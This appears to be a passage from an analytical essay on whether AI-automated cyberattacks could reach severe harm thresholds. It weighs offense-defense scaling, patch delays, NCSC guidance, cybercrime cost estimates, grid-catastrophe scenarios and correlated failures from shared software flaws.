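Defenders can use the same AI models. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. They modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws, using a contest success function, a formula that calculates the attacker's chance of success from the two sides' investments. In both models, rising investment favours the attacker at first and the defender once investment is high enough.

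For software flaws, an invented example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance q of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, on average 100 × q × (1 − q) of them.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker has found, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
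|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

At first, extra searching mostly turns up flaws that the defender hasn't found. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them. In an article for War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe described the limiting case, where the defender has found every flaw and there are none left to exploit. But the last column shows how far away that limit is. An attacker may need only one flaw, so a defender who finds 99% of them can still be breached.

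The example assumes that the attacker and the defender search independently. If both run similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender as long as the defender searches first. This is an argument for giving vetted defenders a new model before anyone else. OpenAI's Linux project is some evidence that searches overlap, since other people had already found more than a third of the 948 flaws.

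Current software still seems to have many flaws left to find. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 in Firefox after earlier AI models had searched it. If each stronger model keeps finding serious flaws in the same code, the part of the table where more searching can help attackers still applies.

### Why a fix doesn't protect everyone

A software maker can fix a flaw once for all its users, whereas attackers have to break into each victim separately. This is the defenders' greatest advantage, and it is strongest for software that updates itself or runs on the maker's own servers. For other software, the owner has to install the patch, which took a median of 43 days in Verizon's data. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was, so finding more flaws can leave owners who are slow to update worse off until they do.

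Some systems never get the patch. Energy companies, for example, still run old equipment not designed to be connected to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Many break-ins also don't involve a flaw that a software maker could fix. The NCSC's November guidance said the frameworks mostly exploit easy weaknesses such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Each organisation has to find and correct these for itself.

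Garfinkel and Dafoe's mechanism could still operate inside a single organisation, because an organisation has a limited number of bad passwords and forgotten servers, and an AI agent can look for them. Fixing them may be harder than finding them. The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the most underrated threat was that AI would reveal how vulnerable organisations are and they would not have the capacity to respond. A government plan would use AI agents to look for weaknesses across the country and defend against attacks. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive similarly asked whether anyone would act on the findings, according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*.

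Whitehouse nevertheless expects defence to gain in the end. He predicted a "painful correction" for companies that can't use AI to defend themselves, followed by a far better situation overall. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models follow roughly the same path. None of them said when the turning point would come, and a lot of harm could occur before it.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok is less worried. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises his argument that attack and defence in cybersecurity have both improved enormously, but the balance between them has not shifted much and attacks have not become more common relative to how much people use the technology. He thinks AI may follow the same course. He also cites broader evidence, including that deaths from war show no long-run trend, but *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that such deaths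 don't measure the balance at all.

The cybersecurity part of his case doesn't depend on war deaths, but it has two weaknesses. If the rate of attacks relative to use stays stable, the number of attacks still rises as use grows. Both sides also relied on skilled people throughout the period he describes, so that period is weak evidence of what happens when one side needs far fewer of them.

### The official advice in December 2026

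*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), written by Haigh, sets out the NCSC's position. The NCSC published it on 1 December alongside the "Zero Energy" results. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. KBY Technologies reported that he meant especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. Haigh did not claim that the models could get past a capable security team.

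Haigh told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He wants them to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet, patch the rest within hours, and replace internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor. Until they replace those systems, he wants them to assume that someone may already have broken into them. Infosecurity Magazine noted that he acknowledged none of this advice is new.

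The gap between "within hours" and a median of 43 days is the best reason to doubt that defence will keep up. Even the three-day rule for US agencies allows more time than the NCSC now recommends.

Roth suggests that organisations expose less by removing every connection, plugin and supplier's access that they can't justify keeping. He reasons that obscurity no longer protects an organisation, because agents have the capacity to search even its custom-built apps and archived web pages. Removing a service has an advantage over patching it faster, because it then needs no patches.

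Automated defence could cut response times from hours to seconds. The NCSC thinks it will be the best answer to automated attacks once it matures, and Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* advertises a product that finds and patches flaws automatically. But defenders have to worry about mistakes more than attackers do. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout pointed out that in a hospital, the wrong automatic response can be as disruptive as an attack. Organisations where an attack would do the most damage are therefore likely to be among the most reluctant to let software act alone.

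### Many moderate losses

If automation caused 400,000 extra incidents a year and each cost its victim $500,000, the total would be $200bn a year, presumably the low end of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

An average loss of $500,000 looks high. The FBI recorded losses of $16.6bn from 859,532 complaints in 2024, or about $19,300 each. At that average, reaching $200bn would take more than ten million extra incidents. Those complaints include frauds against individuals, so the average is too low for an attack on a company. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists single ransoms of $4.4m, $15m and $19m, but these were exceptional cases that made the news. If cheaper attacks make smaller targets worthwhile, the extra victims should also lose less on average than today's.

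The number of incidents is easier to believe. The ransomware crew in the earlier example completed 16.7 attacks a week with an AI system that failed three times out of four. About 460 such crews could carry out 400,000 attacks in a year, while crews working by hand would have to number more than 2,300 to do the same. Both figures assume that there are enough suitable victims and that defenders learn nothing from earlier attacks.

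British figures give another rough check. The UK has about 3% of the world economy, so its share of 400,000 incidents would be around 12,000. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. In early December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there had been more attacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. If he meant the same kind of report, and those six months were average, November had more than 900 reports, an annual rate of about 11,000.

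That is close to the hypothetical 12,000, but it doesn't mean losses are anywhere near $200bn. Burnham didn't explain what he was counting, many of the attacks may have failed, and one month is a short time.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime already costs the world about $500bn a year. The report, written for the research organisation GovAI, has not been formally peer reviewed. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* breaks the total down into about $200bn lost by individuals, $200bn in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100bn in extra spending on defence.

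An extra $200bn would be a 40% increase over that baseline, which is plausible. But the 90% confidence interval runs from $100bn to $1tn. At the bottom of that range, cybercrime would have to triple to add $200bn, while at the top it would have to grow by only a fifth. The uncertainty also means that harm could become severe, by OpenAI's definition, without anyone being able to measure the increase reliably.

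Murray and colleagues, in work led by the non-profit SaferAI, estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of nine scenarios. They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their experts disagreed much less about the chance of success than about quantities such as the number of attackers and attempts, which matter most for the argument about scaling.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) uses much the same formula in a later model. It starts from the $500bn baseline and estimates the effect of an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. To keep the extra harm below $1bn a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. This implies that public access would add about $67bn a year, about a third of $200bn. Even with a $1tn baseline, it would add only about $133bn.

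The estimate would count as catastrophic by the $1bn standard in California's law if the damage came from a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues add up a year of separate attacks. They also chose most of the inputs themselves as illustrations. The real figure could be much lower, or higher for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, so the calculation can't show whether OpenAI's threshold could be reached. It suggests, though, that losses from ordinary cybercrime could grow by tens of billions of dollars without counting as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

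### One catastrophic event

Severe harm could also come from a single attack. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on the US power grid, in which a catastrophic attack means a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people. That is about 700 million person-days without power, about 10,000 times the roughly 70,000 caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid.

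A larger number of ordinary attacks may not make such an event more likely. If each attack had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a catastrophe by accident, 100,000 attacks would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one. But if a catastrophe requires months of preparation and detailed knowledge of a particular grid, ordinary ransomware attacks have no chance of causing it, however many there are. The danger would then come from models that give a capable group new abilities, and such models are closer to OpenAI's Critical level than to High.

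Recent attacks on important institutions have been serious but far smaller than this. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, lost some online services in November 2026 in an attack that Burnham said AI appeared to have enabled. Payments continued as normal, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The NCSC considers it highly likely that ransomware involving AI-powered malware will hit British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Such an attack would not necessarily be catastrophic.

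### When one flaw exposes many targets

*Correlated failure*, in which many organisations fail together because they depend on the same thing, falls between scattered losses and one enormous attack. If 10,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a break-in this year, the number that suffer one will usually be close to 100. If instead they all use the same program and the only risk is a flaw in it, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that attackers can get into all of them.

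The expected number of break-ins is the same, but a bad year is far worse. Incident-response firms can't help 10,000 clients at once, and companies can't rely on suppliers that are also offline. At $500,000 per break-in, one flaw would cause $5bn in direct losses, before counting these knock-on effects.

Automation makes correlated failures more dangerous because an attacker can use a shared flaw against every system that has it before most owners have patched it. WannaCry did this without AI in 2017, but only with a single fixed method. The ConnectWise attack, in which attackers used one supplier's access to reach many customers, is a smaller example.

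Encryption is the most widely shared dependency. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cloudflare and other companies warned that advances in AI could undermine the encryption that protects internet traffic. About 70% of UK internet traffic already uses newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, Whitehouse told reporters, but the internal networks of large organisations will take longer to switch. The NCSC wants them to finish by January 2031. LBC did not report that anyone had used this possible weakness in an attack.

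Correlated failure is the most plausible way for a High model to cause severe harm. It requires neither a new method of attack nor hundreds of thousands of separate successes against defenders who are learning from one another. But it also gives defenders their best opportunity, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it quickly.

### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that defence won't gain as much as attack. The other limits on attackers are weakening or apply only to some attackers, and the number of attempts already appears to be rising. But total harm needn't rise if the success rate falls just as quickly. For example, an attacker who makes five times as many attempts does no more damage if the success rate drops from 10% to 2% and the loss from each success stays the same.

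Current data can't show whether this is happening. iAfrica reported that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both articles cite the security company CrowdStrike. The success rate could be under 5% or well over half, depending on which account is right and what each counts as a breach.

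The claim that more automated attacks would cause severe harm would be heavily undermined if the median time to patch fell from weeks to a day or two, including at small organisations. It would also be heavily undermined if successively stronger models searched the same widely used software and found hardly any new serious flaws. Tests in which ordinary security teams, without advance warning, regularly removed AI agents before the agents reached their objective would be even more direct evidence against it. If attempts keep multiplying while the success rate and the loss per victim hold steady, the claim is probably right, and the total loss will depend mainly on how many attackers get capable models before their targets have caught up on patching.
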